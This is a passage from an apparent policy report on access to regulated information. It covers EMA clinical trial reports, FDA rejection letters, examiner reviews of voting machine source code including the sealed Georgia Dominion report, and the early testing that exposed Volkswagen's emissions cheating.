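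For the backlog from the years of suspension, Quigley (2024), in *Clinical data publication*, proposed publishing a file only when someone asked for it. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, similarly suggested that EMA review commercial redactions only after a request for access. Publishing on request saves work on files nobody wants, but a reader with an urgent question has to wait because the whole process starts only after the request.

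### Who has to prove harm?

Companies continued to argue in court that the law should presume their reports confidential. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a study report on Translarna, a drug for muscular dystrophy, and MSD Animal Health to the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. Both lost in January 2020, although one of the Court of Justice's advisers had recommended the opposite result (Bore, 2020, *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents lodged*).

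The Court held that an EU agency may presume that a whole category of documents is confidential but does not have to. EMA was therefore free to examine each report and release what was harmless. The ruling protects a regulator that wants to release documents, but it gives much less help to someone requesting them from a regulator that prefers to withhold them.

The Court also ruled that a company must explain, before the agency decides, the nature, purpose and scope of the data and how their release would harm the company. A vague warning that someone might misuse the data is not enough. PTC had not told EMA which passages would damage it, and the Court would not consider witness statements that the companies produced after the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020). The agency can test an objection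 only if it hears it in time, and without a deadline a company could save its best evidence for a judge.

### Canada wrote the answer into law, and the FDA did not

In 2014, Canada passed Vanessa's Law, named after a 15-year-old who died after taking a stomach drug. The law lets the health minister disclose confidential business information, without the company's consent, to people who work to protect public health. Peter Doshi, a researcher on the Cochrane review of Tamiflu, used it to request trial reports on vaccines and influenza drugs. The regulator, Health Canada, insisted that he sign a confidentiality agreement first. In *Doshi v. Canada* (2018), the Federal Court found this unreasonable because Health Canada had made a blanket demand for secrecy and ignored the law's aim of making trial data more open.

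Canada's new regulations in 2019 removed most of the need for such disputes. Once Health Canada has made a final decision on a drug, the clinical information in the application stops being confidential business information, except for data the company did not use to support the application and tests and methods that only that company uses. The company must justify each redaction under one of these exceptions. Because the rule is in a regulation, Health Canada can't drop it as easily as EMA's board suspended Policy 0070. The two agencies have since begun a pilot in which one reviews the redactions and both publish the result.

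The FDA opened a different kind of file, the letters it sends companies to explain why it has declined to approve a drug. For years, the public usually had to rely on the company's own account of the letter. In a 2015 *BMJ* paper, Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, compared 61 of these letters with the companies' announcements. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the release gave none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients taking the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

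In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, all for drugs it had since approved. It added 89 in September, including some for drugs it had not approved, and said it would release new letters promptly. By late 2026 it appeared to have paused the releases. No rule required the FDA to keep publishing the letters, so it could stop without having to show that they were confidential.

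### What did openness achieve?

In a 2016 *PLOS Medicine* paper, Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche compared the orlistat reports that EMA released in 2011 with the published articles on the same seven trials. The articles gave between 3% and 33% of the adverse events that the trials' investigators had reported, because their authors had filtered the events afterwards. Six of the seven articles nevertheless stated that the investigators had recorded all adverse events.

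In the first year of Policy 0070, about 3,600 people used EMA's website and downloaded documents more than 80,000 times. Of the 131 people who answered EMA's survey of users, 62% were connected with the drug industry and 14% were academic researchers. Industry users said they monitored competitors and checked how others had complied with the policy. The survey was small and its respondents were self-selected, but it supports the industry's prediction that rivals would read the files.

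Evidence that this reading caused harm is much weaker. PTC and MSD had strong reasons to document their losses in detail, but neither identified the damaging passages when it needed to. European law also stops makers of generic drugs from relying on the original company's data for several years, even if the data are public. That protection doesn't apply outside the EU, where the watermark is a modest defence against a rival who submits a copied report. Nobody reported identifying a patient in the first year. In one case a company's redactions left the text readable, and EMA withdrew the documents within hours of a reader's warning.

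The delay between 2007 and 2011 was mostly due to secrecy, since the Ombudsman found nothing commercially confidential in the reports EMA was withholding. The secrecy probably made little difference to how long rimonabant stayed on sale, because EMA itself had the data and acted on the drug. The gap after 2018 arose because the agency had assigned its staff to other work, even though the rules still favoured publication and companies had complied with them.

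## Giving examiners the source code: voting machines

A modern voting machine is a computer, so judging how it counts votes means examining its software. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and then convert it into a form that the machine can run but people can barely follow. In the 2000s, the main American voting machine makers treated their source code as a trade secret. They let test laboratories read it but tried to keep it from almost everyone else.

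### How a voting machine gets its certificate

The federal standards for voting machines are voluntary, but most states have made them binding by law. A maker submits its machine to a test laboratory, which checks the hardware and software against the standards. Until 2006 the National Association of State Election Directors accredited the laboratories. It received no federal money, and a handful of current and former state officials volunteered to monitor the testing.

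*U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007), a New York Times article, reported that voting machine makers hired and paid the testing laboratories and kept most of the results confidential. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist who examined machines for Pennsylvania, told Drew that about half of those he examined had significant defects the laboratories should have caught.

After the disputed presidential count in Florida in 2000, Congress created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to accredit testing laboratories and certify voting machines. The federal government also spent more than $3 billion helping states and counties buy electronic machines. But the EAC had a small budget and did not finish setting up its oversight until December 2006, when much of the equipment was already in use.

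The makers continued to pay for the tests. The EAC's director, Tom Wilkey, explained in Roll Call's *The Facts About Voting System Test Labs* (2007) that federal law did not let the commission collect money from the makers and pay the laboratories itself. It therefore could not assign laboratories to machines unless Congress gave it the power and the funds.

### Ciber's failed assessment

Ciber was the country's largest tester of voting software. In July 2006 the EAC began checking the existing laboratories so that they could keep working until its permanent scheme was ready. Its assessor spent six days with Ciber and its partner Wyle, which mainly tested hardware. Freeman (2006), in *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report*, found that Ciber's testing unit was a small branch office that did not follow its own quality procedures. It had no standard tests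 and instead used tests the maker had developed or wrote new ones for each product. Ciber's reports described so little of the testing that a reader could not tell whether it was complete. When Freeman compared them with Wyle's reports, he found that some tests had not been done because each laboratory had left them to the other.

In August the EAC accredited Wyle and a third laboratory, SysTest, but not Ciber, which could therefore no longer approve new systems in most states. In September it told Ciber to develop standard tests and stop relying on makers' test plans, according to *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER’s application Under EAC Interim Laboratory* (Wilkey, 2007). The machines that Ciber had already tested kept their certificates, and voters used them in that November's elections, as Burstein and Hall (2007) pointed out in *Unlike Ballots, EAC Shouldn’t Be Secretive*. The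 EAC did not tell the public about the problem, which came to light in Drew's article on 4 January 2007, more than five months after the assessment.

Three weeks later, in *Release of assessment reports and other documentation related to CIBER's interim accreditation* (2007), Wilkey wrote that the EAC had thought it improper to publish papers from an unfinished assessment. It was now posting them only because Ciber had given them to a third party. It makes some sense to let a laboratory correct its faults before publishing a damning report, but the EAC could have done so while disclosing that Ciber had failed to win accreditation. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued in testimony that the government should promptly publish its evaluations of laboratories whether they pass or fail.

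Ciber maintained that its testing was sound and that the EAC merely disliked how it had documented the work, but its reports contained too little detail for anyone to check this. The EAC ended the application in June 2007 because Ciber had not reported a change in key staff, according to the agency's letter (Election Assistance Commission, 2007). Two former Ciber employees had joined Wyle. Ciber later gained accreditation under a separate federal laboratory programme, according to *CIBER Granted Voting System Testing Accreditation* in Government Technology.

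If the EAC had announced the result in July 2006 instead of keeping it secret, election officials would have had more than three months' warning. That would have been too little time to replace the machines, but officials whose machines produced paper records could have planned to check more of those records by hand. The poor testing had more to do with a lack of staff and standard tests, and perhaps with a laboratory's wish to keep its customers, than with secrecy.

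### What other examiners found in the code

In 2003, part of the source code for a widely used touchscreen voting machine appeared on the internet. Its maker, Diebold, had machines in 37 states. Four computer scientists analysed the code without needing Diebold's permission or signing an agreement. They had about 50,000 lines of code for the voting terminal but none for the central computer that adds up the results. In *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004), they found that voters could cast extra ballots undetected, that Diebold had misused encryption or left it out, and that the company had little control over changes to its own code. Consultants hired by Maryland and Ohio later confirmed many of the problems.

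California went much further in 2007. Its secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the Top-to-Bottom Review of machines from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The University of California led the review, which involved 42 researchers, according to Blaze's *California voting systems code review now released*. Separate teams read the source code, attacked the machines and studied the documents.

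The Sequoia code team worked in a locked and alarmed room at Berkeley, which even the cleaners could not enter. The computers had no internet connection, and the researchers locked the drives holding the code in a safe whenever they left. They destroyed their copies when the review ended. Their public report, *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007), described the weaknesses but left file names and line numbers to a confidential annex.

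The team had just over six weeks to review more than 800,000 lines of code. The researchers thought they could realistically read about 100 lines an hour, so reading it all would have taken 8,000 hours. They concentrated on the parts that mattered most for security and stopped looking for a type of flaw once they had good evidence of it. They warned that this approach was unlikely to find a flaw that a programmer had deliberately hidden.

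Ohio's secretary of state, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned a similar study, EVEREST, later that year. It covered systems from Hart, Premier (Diebold's renamed voting business), and Election Systems & Software (ES&S), whose full system had never had a detailed security review that included the source code. In *EVEREST*, McDaniel, Butler and colleagues (2007) were able to subvert every system they received, often in ways that would leave no trace.

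| Review | Access | Team and time | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked Diebold code, 2003 | Code for the voting terminal, with no agreement | Four researchers, no set period | Maryland and Ohio commissioned further studies |
| California, 2007 | Code, documents and machines from three makers, under strict security | 42 researchers, about seven weeks | Bowen withdrew approval of the systems, then restored it with conditions |
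| Ohio, 2007 | Code, documents and machines from three makers, with gaps | 21 researchers and two policy advisers, nine weeks | Brunner recommended replacing touchscreens with paper ballots counted centrally |

The two state reviews found largely the same kinds of flaws in every maker's system. Encryption was weak or missing, controls on who could change the software or the results were easy to bypass, and the machines' logs were unreliable. Wagner told a security conference, in *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, that malicious software could spread from one machine to others across a county in all three of California's systems. Bowen's conditions for continued use included withdrawing any machine that crashed and checking all its votes by hand, according to the EFF, a digital rights group.

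These systems had all passed laboratory testing, and the laboratories had read source code too. Ciber reviewed the code for the central counting computers and, by 2006, for the voting devices. A lack of access to the code therefore can't explain why the laboratories missed so much. They were checking a list of requirements for a paying client, whereas the academics were looking for ways to defeat the machines.

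*Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System* (Hoke and Kettyle, 2007) compared the laboratories' reports on the Diebold system that California was reviewing. Hoke and Kettyle found Wyle's hardware reports reasonably thorough, but they could not tell from Ciber's 16-page report on the software and documents how well the system met the federal standards. The laboratories had also skipped some of the code. California had commissioned *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter* (Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop, 2006) partly because the laboratories had not thoroughly examined one set of Diebold's programs.

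Even the state reviewers did not get everything they needed. In Ohio, the makers withheld code written by other companies, saying their licences did not allow them to share it. The reviewers also lacked the tools to convert the source code into working software, so they could not confirm that it matched what the machines ran. Premier let them read the full versions of earlier security reports only after they had finished most of their work, with lawyers present and limits on taking notes, and Hart never let them read its full reports. In California, Diebold's technical documents for the laboratories reached Hoke and Kettyle on the day their analysis was due to end. A right of access needs to set a delivery date and list the materials that examiners must receive in addition to the code.

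### The makers' case for secrecy

The makers made the usual commercial argument for trade secrets, that rivals could copy work they had not paid for. Holly adds in *Trade Secret Policy and Election Companies* that the public could obtain code held by a state through records requests if the law did not exempt trade secrets. Neither concern is a strong reason to keep the code from researchers who work in a locked room and destroy their copies afterwards.

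The makers also argued that California's tests were unrealistic because the researchers had code and time that an attacker would lack and did not face the usual locks, seals and poll workers. Blaze and colleagues accepted part of this. They had not studied how counties used the machines, so they could not estimate how likely an attack was to succeed in a real election. But they thought a sophisticated attacker could match their results without the code. McDaniel and colleagues wrote that most of the problems they found could be exploited with only limited access to the equipment.

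That weakens the security case for secrecy, but it also raises the question of how much examiners need the code. A company that tested ES&S equipment for Ohio without the source code still found many vulnerabilities. Having the code speeds up the search, but it matters more when a machine has produced a strange result and someone has to find out whether the software caused it.

### Sarasota: 18,000 missing votes and no fault found

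In November 2006 the Republican Vern Buchanan beat the Democrat Christine Jennings by 369 votes for a seat in Congress from Florida. In Sarasota County, about 18,000 ballots cast on ES&S touchscreens had no recorded choice in that race. This was about 15% of the touchscreen ballots, compared with less than 3% of mailed paper ballots. Jennings had carried the county, so the missing votes could easily have changed the result. The machines kept no paper record that officials could recount.

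Jennings asked a state court to let experts examine the source code. ES&S objected that it was a trade secret, and in December 2006 the judge refused the request, finding that Jennings had offered only speculation that the software was at fault. Jennings was in the same position as the Danish researchers who asked for drug trial reports, because the evidence that might justify access was in the material they wanted to see.

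Florida's Department of State had meanwhile commissioned its own review. A team of eight led from Florida State University read the code and reported in February 2007 that they had found security weaknesses but no fault that could explain the missing votes. Two of the team later helped direct California's review. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, then checked that a sample of the machines ran the certified software, and it cast test ballots in 112 different ways. It reported in February 2008 that it had found no problem, though it could not rule one out completely. The House of Representatives dismissed Jennings's challenge that month.

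The most likely cause was the ballot layout. The two-candidate race for Congress appeared at the top of a screen mostly filled by the long list of candidates for governor, so it was easy to miss.

Jennings's experts would probably not have found a fault or recovered any votes if they had been given access. On the counterfactual test, secrecy therefore contributed little or nothing to the loss of the votes. It did make the result harder to accept, because the company whose product was under suspicion had kept the losing side from examining it, and the people who did examine it worked for the state that had approved the machine. Buchanan also hired the president of SysTest, one of the test laboratories, to monitor the state's examination. Drew reported that this did not seem to break the ethics rules, since SysTest had not tested Sarasota's software, but critics thought it looked partisan.

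A court could have let one expert from each side read the code under a confidentiality order. A shared finding of no fault would have been more convincing to Jennings's supporters than one from the state. It still would not have shown how those 18,000 people meant to vote. Only a paper record could have shown that, and only for any who had made a choice.

### New Jersey: a legal threat, then a court order

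In New Jersey's presidential primary of February 2008, some Sequoia voting machines printed party turnout figures that did not match the votes. Sequoia blamed poll workers for pressing the wrong buttons. Union County's clerk wanted Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, to examine the machines. In March, Sequoia warned Felten and a colleague, Andrew Appel, that it had hired lawyers to stop any analysis that broke its licence terms. The county dropped the plan.

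The machines got an independent examination only because campaigners were already suing the state over its paperless voting. The judge in that case ordered that the campaigners' experts be given access to the machines and the source code. Appel and five others examined them in the summer of 2008. They found that someone with access to a machine could replace its vote-counting program in about seven minutes. They also traced the primary's odd figures to a programming error, which poll workers had triggered by pressing buttons in an order the software should have rejected.

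The judge withheld the report for several weeks, then allowed the release of a redacted version in October 2008. The judge eventually let New Jersey keep its machines but ordered better security. In a later case, a federal court kept a similar report on Georgia's machines sealed for almost two years.

Here secrecy directly delayed an examination. The county had a machine with an unexplained fault and experts willing to examine it, but the maker needed only a letter to stop them. The lawsuit limited the delay to a few months, but a county in a state with no such lawsuit would have had no obvious way to get an answer. A public buyer can prevent this by writing a right to independent testing into the purchase contract. Copyright law may be a separate obstacle, as it was for people examining the software in cars.

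### North Carolina makes access a condition of sale

After a voting machine in Carteret County lost more than 4,400 votes, North Carolina passed a law in 2005 requiring makers to place their source code in escrow. This means leaving a copy with an independent holder who releases it under agreed conditions. State officials and representatives of the political parties could have the code examined.

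Diebold sued. According to Levine, it argued that its machines contained other companies' software, which it had no right to hand over. A judge dismissed the case, and Diebold withdrew from the state rather than comply. ES&S accepted the terms and was the state's only supplier for more than a decade.

This supports both sides. The law did not leave the state without voting machines, and one large maker evidently valued the contract more than complete secrecy. But the state lost much of its choice of supplier. Diebold's objection also had some merit, since a maker that buys a standard operating system often can't get its source code. A drafter could exempt common commercial software if the maker lists it and lets examiners test how the machine uses it. The exempted software could still contain hidden flaws, a concern McDaniel and colleagues had about the outside code they could not read.

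Escrow can also help a regulator when a company is slow to hand over its code. California gave voting machine makers 30 days from late March 2007 to supply material for its review. ES&S sent its code only on 26 June, a few days after Secretary of State Bowen began trying to get it from the company's escrow holder, according to electionline (2007). Bowen withdrew approval of the ES&S system used in Los Angeles County because of the delay. She approved it again, with conditions, in January 2008, after reviewers examined the code.

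A copy in escrow is useful only if someone has the right, the skill and the money to read it, and if it matches the software in the machines. Certification now addresses the matching problem with a "trusted build", in which a laboratory converts the code it has reviewed into working software and records a digital fingerprint of the result. Officials can then check the software on their own machines against that fingerprint.

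### Code access and laboratory reports in 2026

The EAC now posts test plans and test reports for the systems it certifies, so outsiders can see what a laboratory claims to have tested. The makers still choose and pay the laboratories. Most source code remains confidential, although the laboratories read it, as do examiners for some states, including California. One non-profit maker, VotingWorks, publishes its code and has customers in Mississippi and New Hampshire. This shows that a maker can sell machines without keeping its code secret, but VotingWorks has relied on donations, so its example does not settle the argument about commercial investment.

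The latest federal guidelines, which the EAC adopted in 2021, make election results less dependent on the code. They require "software independence", meaning that an undetected error in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in an election's outcome. In practice this usually means a paper record that voters can check and officials can recount. Most machines in use are still certified under older guidelines, but nearly all American votes now have a paper record.

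Secrecy was probably the main reason the public remained unaware of the flaws in the older machines for so long. Capable reviewers were available, and four of them found serious problems once part of the code leaked. Secrecy does less to explain why the older machines were certified, because the laboratories had the code and still approved the machines. Publishing the laboratories' reports would have exposed the inadequate testing, but better testing also required tougher standards and a different way of paying for the work. Disclosure did not guarantee action either. Maryland's own consultants confirmed the 2003 findings, but the state kept using Diebold's paperless touchscreens until 2014.

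## Deciding when to publish security flaws: the sealed report on Georgia's voting machines

A security exemption, such as the one for the confidential annex to California's review of Sequoia's code, needs different rules from a trade-secret exemption. A secret formula can stay valuable for as long as its owner sells the product, but publishing a security flaw becomes less dangerous as people fix it. The rules therefore have to specify who learns of the flaw first and when everyone else does.

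### Telling the maker first

Security researchers who find a flaw usually follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure. They give the product's maker everything it needs to reproduce the flaw and warn that they will publish after a set period, generally about 90 days. The maker uses that time to write and distribute a patch. The researchers then publish the details, so that customers can install the patch or stop using the product.

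Fifteen computer security experts defended this procedure in *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* (2023), on the blog Freedom to Tinker. They wrote that before deadlines became normal, makers ignored flaws or called them theoretical, and sometimes took years to patch them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, had published 1,791 findings after 90 days and held back only six for longer, none beyond 216 days.

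The procedure rests partly on the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 argument that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. A defence that depends on a secret design fails once somebody steals the design or works it out.

But Kerckhoffs was advising designers, so his principle helps less with a badly designed machine already in use. An army can change a stolen key quickly, but Georgia had bought 33,100 touchscreen voting devices and 3,800 ballot scanners, and a patch for them had to pass federal certification before county staff could install it. If a researcher publishes on day 90, voters may have to use machines with publicly known, unrepaired flaws for months.

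### Two years under seal

The lawsuit *Curling v. Raffensperger* began in 2017 as a challenge to Georgia's paperless Diebold touchscreens. The state never patched the flaws that California's review had found in the same models, and Judge Amy Totenberg ordered it to replace the machines by the start of 2020.

Georgia chose a system from Dominion Voting Systems. Voters make their choices on a touchscreen, which prints them on a paper ballot as text and as a QR code. Scanners read the votes from the QR code, which voters can't read themselves. The plaintiffs challenged this system too, and in September 2020 the court let their experts test it.

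J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about 12 person-weeks on the work. The worst flaw they found involved the file that describes each election's ballot. County staff prepare it on a central computer and carry it to every touchscreen on a USB stick. An attacker who altered that file could install malicious software on all the county's touchscreens without going near them.

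That software could change only the QR code, which a hand count of the printed text would expose. If it changed both the code and the text, no audit would find the fraud because every record would be wrong. Voters might notice the altered text, but when Halderman ran a mock election on rigged devices, only about 6% of the test voters reported the errors. Neither the researchers nor federal officials found evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in a real election.

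Halderman filed the report under seal on 1 July 2021. At a hearing that month, Totenberg restricted it to "attorneys' eyes only", which excluded Dominion's engineers, according to The Daily Beast's *Judge Seals Report on Voting Machine Vulnerability*. The table shows what happened to the report from then until the next presidential election.

| Period | Length | Who could act on the findings |
|---|---|---|
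| 1 July 2021 to 4 February 2022 | 7 months | Georgia, whose lawyers had the report |
| 4 February to 3 June 2022 | 4 months | Also Dominion and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| 3 June 2022 to 16 March 2023 | 9½ months | Also other election offices, using a short federal advisory but with no certified patch |
| 16 March to 14 June 2023 | 3 months | The same offices, now with a certified patch |
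| 14 June 2023 to 5 November 2024 | Nearly 17 months | Anyone, using a lightly redacted report |

The first seven months of the seal are the hardest to defend. CISA had said it was ready to check the findings and help Dominion patch the machines, The Daily Beast reported, but the seal kept the agency from seeing the report. In December 2021 the court told the parties to share the report with Dominion, which received an unredacted copy on 4 February 2022.

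Georgia's secretary of state's office reviewed the report only after Judge Totenberg made clear in January 2022 that election officials could see it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Totenberg said in court that the state's lawyers had not wanted to acknowledge the report when the plaintiffs asked to share it.

Louisiana, which used the same device for early voting in a mode that left no paper record, asked for a copy of the report and offered to accept the court's secrecy terms. Totenberg, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, refused in January 2022. She explained in her *Order* (2022) that hackers might misuse the report and that granting one request could "open the floodgates" to others. She suggested that Louisiana could hire Halderman to examine its own system, though the state would then have been paying to look for flaws he had already described.

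CISA confirmed the findings in June 2022. In *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X*, the agency listed nine flaws and urged officials to reduce the risks "as soon as possible" with locks, tamper-evident seals, new encryption keys and audits of the printed text. The advisory had few technical details, and Halderman thought this made it hard for officials to see why the precautions mattered.

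By the time the court unsealed the report, Georgia had announced that it would not install the patch until after the 2024 presidential election. Officials said an earlier update was unrealistic because of the time and labour it would take, according to WABE's *Critics blast Georgia's plan to delay software updates on its voting machines*. They planned instead to check the software's digital fingerprint in each county. But one of the nine flaws CISA listed was that malicious software could falsify the fingerprint a touchscreen displayed. Even an accurate fingerprint would only confirm that the machine was running the unpatched version.

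### MITRE's reply and the copied software

Dominion commissioned its own assessment from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs federal research centres. Dominion's lawyers supplied 21 technical documents but no voting equipment. MITRE therefore assumed that the attacks worked in a laboratory and considered whether anyone could use them to change a Georgia election.

In its *Independent Technical Review* (2022), MITRE judged all six attack scenarios "operationally infeasible". It said five would affect too few votes, on one device at a time. The sixth, through the county's central computer, could spread widely, but MITRE thought attackers could not get the necessary access to software and equipment. In a footnote, it said the assessment "assumes strict and effective controlled access" to both. In support, MITRE listed state laws and rules on locks, seals and custody, but it did not test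 whether counties followed them. It also said it had too little information to assess the attack that audits can't catch, which changes both the QR code and the text.

MITRE was right that procedures matter. CISA also said that careful election offices could prevent or detect the attacks. According to Votebeat, Juan Gilbert, a University of Florida computer scientist who read the sealed report, found it much less dire than Halderman did. But MITRE's assumption that access would be restricted was weak, because at least one county had already let outsiders in.

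In January 2021, officials in Coffee County, Georgia, allowed a computer forensics team working for allies of Donald Trump to copy the county's election software. Skoglund (2022), an expert who analysed the evidence for the lawsuit, found that the team took complete copies from the central computer, a scanner and the touchscreens. By June 2021 the material had reached at least ten people connected with at least seven organisations. The copying and sharing happened before Totenberg sealed the report, but the breach became known only later, through the lawsuit.

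Sealing the report protected much less once the software had been copied, because anyone with a copy could look for the same flaws and test attacks on it. The seal still kept those people from reading the report, which might have saved them weeks of work, and it still hindered attackers without the software. But it also kept the report from election officials in other states.

MITRE's report is dated July 2022. By then, TrustTheVote (2022), an election technology group, was already discussing the Coffee County copying as a risk to Dominion's products. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, nevertheless cited the report in June 2023 as proof that the state's elections were secure. More than 25 experts asked MITRE to retract it, arguing that it ignored how counties actually stored and handled the machines.

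### The case for sealing

Totenberg had good reason to be careful in 2021. Trump's supporters were falsely claiming that Dominion machines had stolen the 2020 election, and they could easily misquote a report that found real flaws in those machines but did not examine that election. "I have seen how this can blow up," she said. She also feared that if Dominion's employees received the report, it could have to be disclosed in the company's defamation suits. Halderman shared that worry and had proposed a confidential meeting with Dominion, but by mid-July the company had not agreed.

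The strongest argument for a temporary seal came from CISA. By February 2022 Georgia wanted the report released as soon as possible, and the plaintiffs wanted a redacted version out within 30 days. CISA opposed both in its *Notice* (2022) to the court, warning that even a redacted report could help attackers before Dominion had written a patch and election offices had tested and installed it. This was a sound reason to keep the report sealed during the repair, but not during the earlier months, when neither Dominion nor CISA had the report.

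The argument about public confidence is weaker. Richard DeMillo, a former chief technology officer of Hewlett-Packard, warned in 2021 that secrecy would help conspiracy theorists, who could say that officials "know secrets and they're not telling us". Many people distrusted the machines before the report existed, and suspicion has continued since its release, so it is hard to tell whether sealing or publishing it did more harm.

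### No ruling on safety, and no patch by late 2026

Totenberg dismissed the lawsuit on 31 March 2025. According to ABC News' *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting*, the plaintiffs had not proved that the voting system stopped them from voting or kept their votes from being counted, so they lacked standing to sue and she could not rule on the merits. The Georgia Recorder reported that she still had substantial concerns about the system.

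Georgia had still not installed the patch in 2026. The legislature had given Raffensperger no money for it, according to Fortune (2026). Lawmakers had banned the counting of QR codes from July 2026, but in June they postponed the ban to January 2028. *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028* (Groves, 2026) reports that a nine-member committee will recommend standards for a new system.

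Shortly before early voting began in October 2026, the State Election Board's executive director asked the Trump administration to examine the machines and require security upgrades. *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* (Groves, 2026) also describes a privacy flaw, made easier to exploit by artificial intelligence, that could let someone use public election records to work out how a person voted. The state has no money for upgrades, so officials are relying on secrecy until a repair is funded. They are working with vendors to scramble records before release, and have told counties to redact some information and refuse some requests.

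Sealing the report probably delayed the patch by about seven months. If Dominion and CISA had received the report on the day Halderman filed it and had worked at the same pace, the certified patch might have arrived in August 2022 instead of March 2023. Georgia's voters would probably have gained nothing from an earlier patch, because the state had still not installed it by the 2024 election, when it had been available for nearly 20 months. Georgia lacked the funding and political will to install it, and publishing the report did not change that. Halderman proposes that regulators withdraw certification from vulnerable software once a patch exists.

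### Terms for a security exemption

An exemption should name the harm it is meant to prevent, such as an attack through a particular unrepaired flaw. Loss of public confidence should not qualify, because it could justify secrecy indefinitely. People could still misquote a report after a patch had ended the danger of an attack. Officials can answer false claims more directly by disclosing the flaws and stating whether they have any evidence that anyone has exploited them, as CISA did.

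The exemption should also name who receives the full findings immediately. For a voting machine, these are the maker, the responsible federal agency and every state that uses the machine, all bound to keep the findings confidential. More recipients make a leak more likely, but states need to know about a flaw to protect themselves against it.

Secrecy also needs an end date, and the seal on Halderman's report had none. CISA's notice favoured publishing flaws after users had applied the repairs. Taken literally, that rule would keep flaws secret until the slowest customer had finished the repairs, and the flaws in Georgia's machines would still be secret in late 2026. CISA issued its advisory without waiting that long.

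A 90-day limit for publishing everything would be too short for certified equipment, since federal testing alone took about five months for Dominion's patch. A drafter could set one date for a summary of the flaws and precautions, and a later one for the full report, without the few details most useful to an attacker. With limits of 90 days and one year, the summary of Halderman's findings would have appeared in September 2021, eight months before CISA's advisory. The report would have followed in July 2022, almost a year before it was actually released.

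In July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain published a guide for companies that receive reports of security flaws. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, the agencies recommend dropping contract terms that bar researchers from ever disclosing a flaw. The guide is voluntary, so regulators who want this protection have to write it into their own rules.

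Finally, someone other than the maker or the customer should rule on extensions, since either may gain from delay. A court can do this if it has independent technical advice. Anyone who requests an extension should have to identify the unfinished repair, say when it will be ready, and show what attackers would learn from publication that they could not already find out. If nobody applies before the deadline, the court or agency holding the report should publish it.

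## Testing without relying on the maker's account: vehicle emissions

Examiners of voting machines needed a leak, a court order or a state's backing to find out how the software worked. A car's exhaust is easier to check, because anyone with the car and suitable instruments can measure it. In 2013 a university team measured the exhaust of three diesel cars, and the results eventually led to the discovery of the software Volkswagen had used to cheat American and European emissions tests.

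### How a car gets approved

Before selling a new car model, a carmaker must show that the exhaust meets legal limits. A driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds called a test cycle. The main American cycle lasts about 31 minutes and covers 18 km. Because the cycle is public and never varies, different laboratories can repeat the test and compare results, but the carmaker also knows in advance how the car will be driven.

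In the United States, makers test most models in their own laboratories and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which charges them fees and retests a sample. In the European Union, a maker needs approval from only one national authority to sell a model in every member state. The maker chooses the authority and pays a technical service, usually a private testing firm, to run or witness the tests. Like the laboratories that certified American voting machines, these firms have a financial reason not to upset their clients.

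American and European law both ban defeat devices, and *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) found the two definitions almost identical. A defeat device is any element of a car's design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and responds by making the emission controls less effective in normal driving. Both laws exempt designs that protect the engine from damage, work only while the engine starts, or respond to conditions the official test already covers.

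The disclosure rules differed much more. American rules required makers to list every device or piece of software that adjusted the emission controls, justify each one and explain why it was not a defeat device. The EPA could then refuse approval. The European rules of 2008 had no procedure for declaring such software or claiming an exception, and did not say who should judge a claim. Makers of diesel cars did have to tell the authority how exhaust gas recirculation worked in the cold. This control feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine to reduce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. The authorities did not publish what the makers told them.

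### Three diesels in California

By 2012, European measurements had shown that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, decided to test diesels sold in the United States, where the NOx limit was 43.5 milligrams per kilometre, compared with 180 in Europe. According to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University, the ICCT was looking for clean cars to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible.

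The centre proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests this money funded. The researchers fitted three cars with portable equipment that measured the exhaust as the cars moved, then drove five Californian routes, including motorways, city centres and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. For comparison, researchers tested two of the cars on the official test cycle at the laboratory of the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB).

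| Car | NOx in the laboratory (limit 43.5 mg/km) | NOx on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 22 mg/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 16 mg/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not part of the comparison | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route |

The 2014 report did not name the carmakers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

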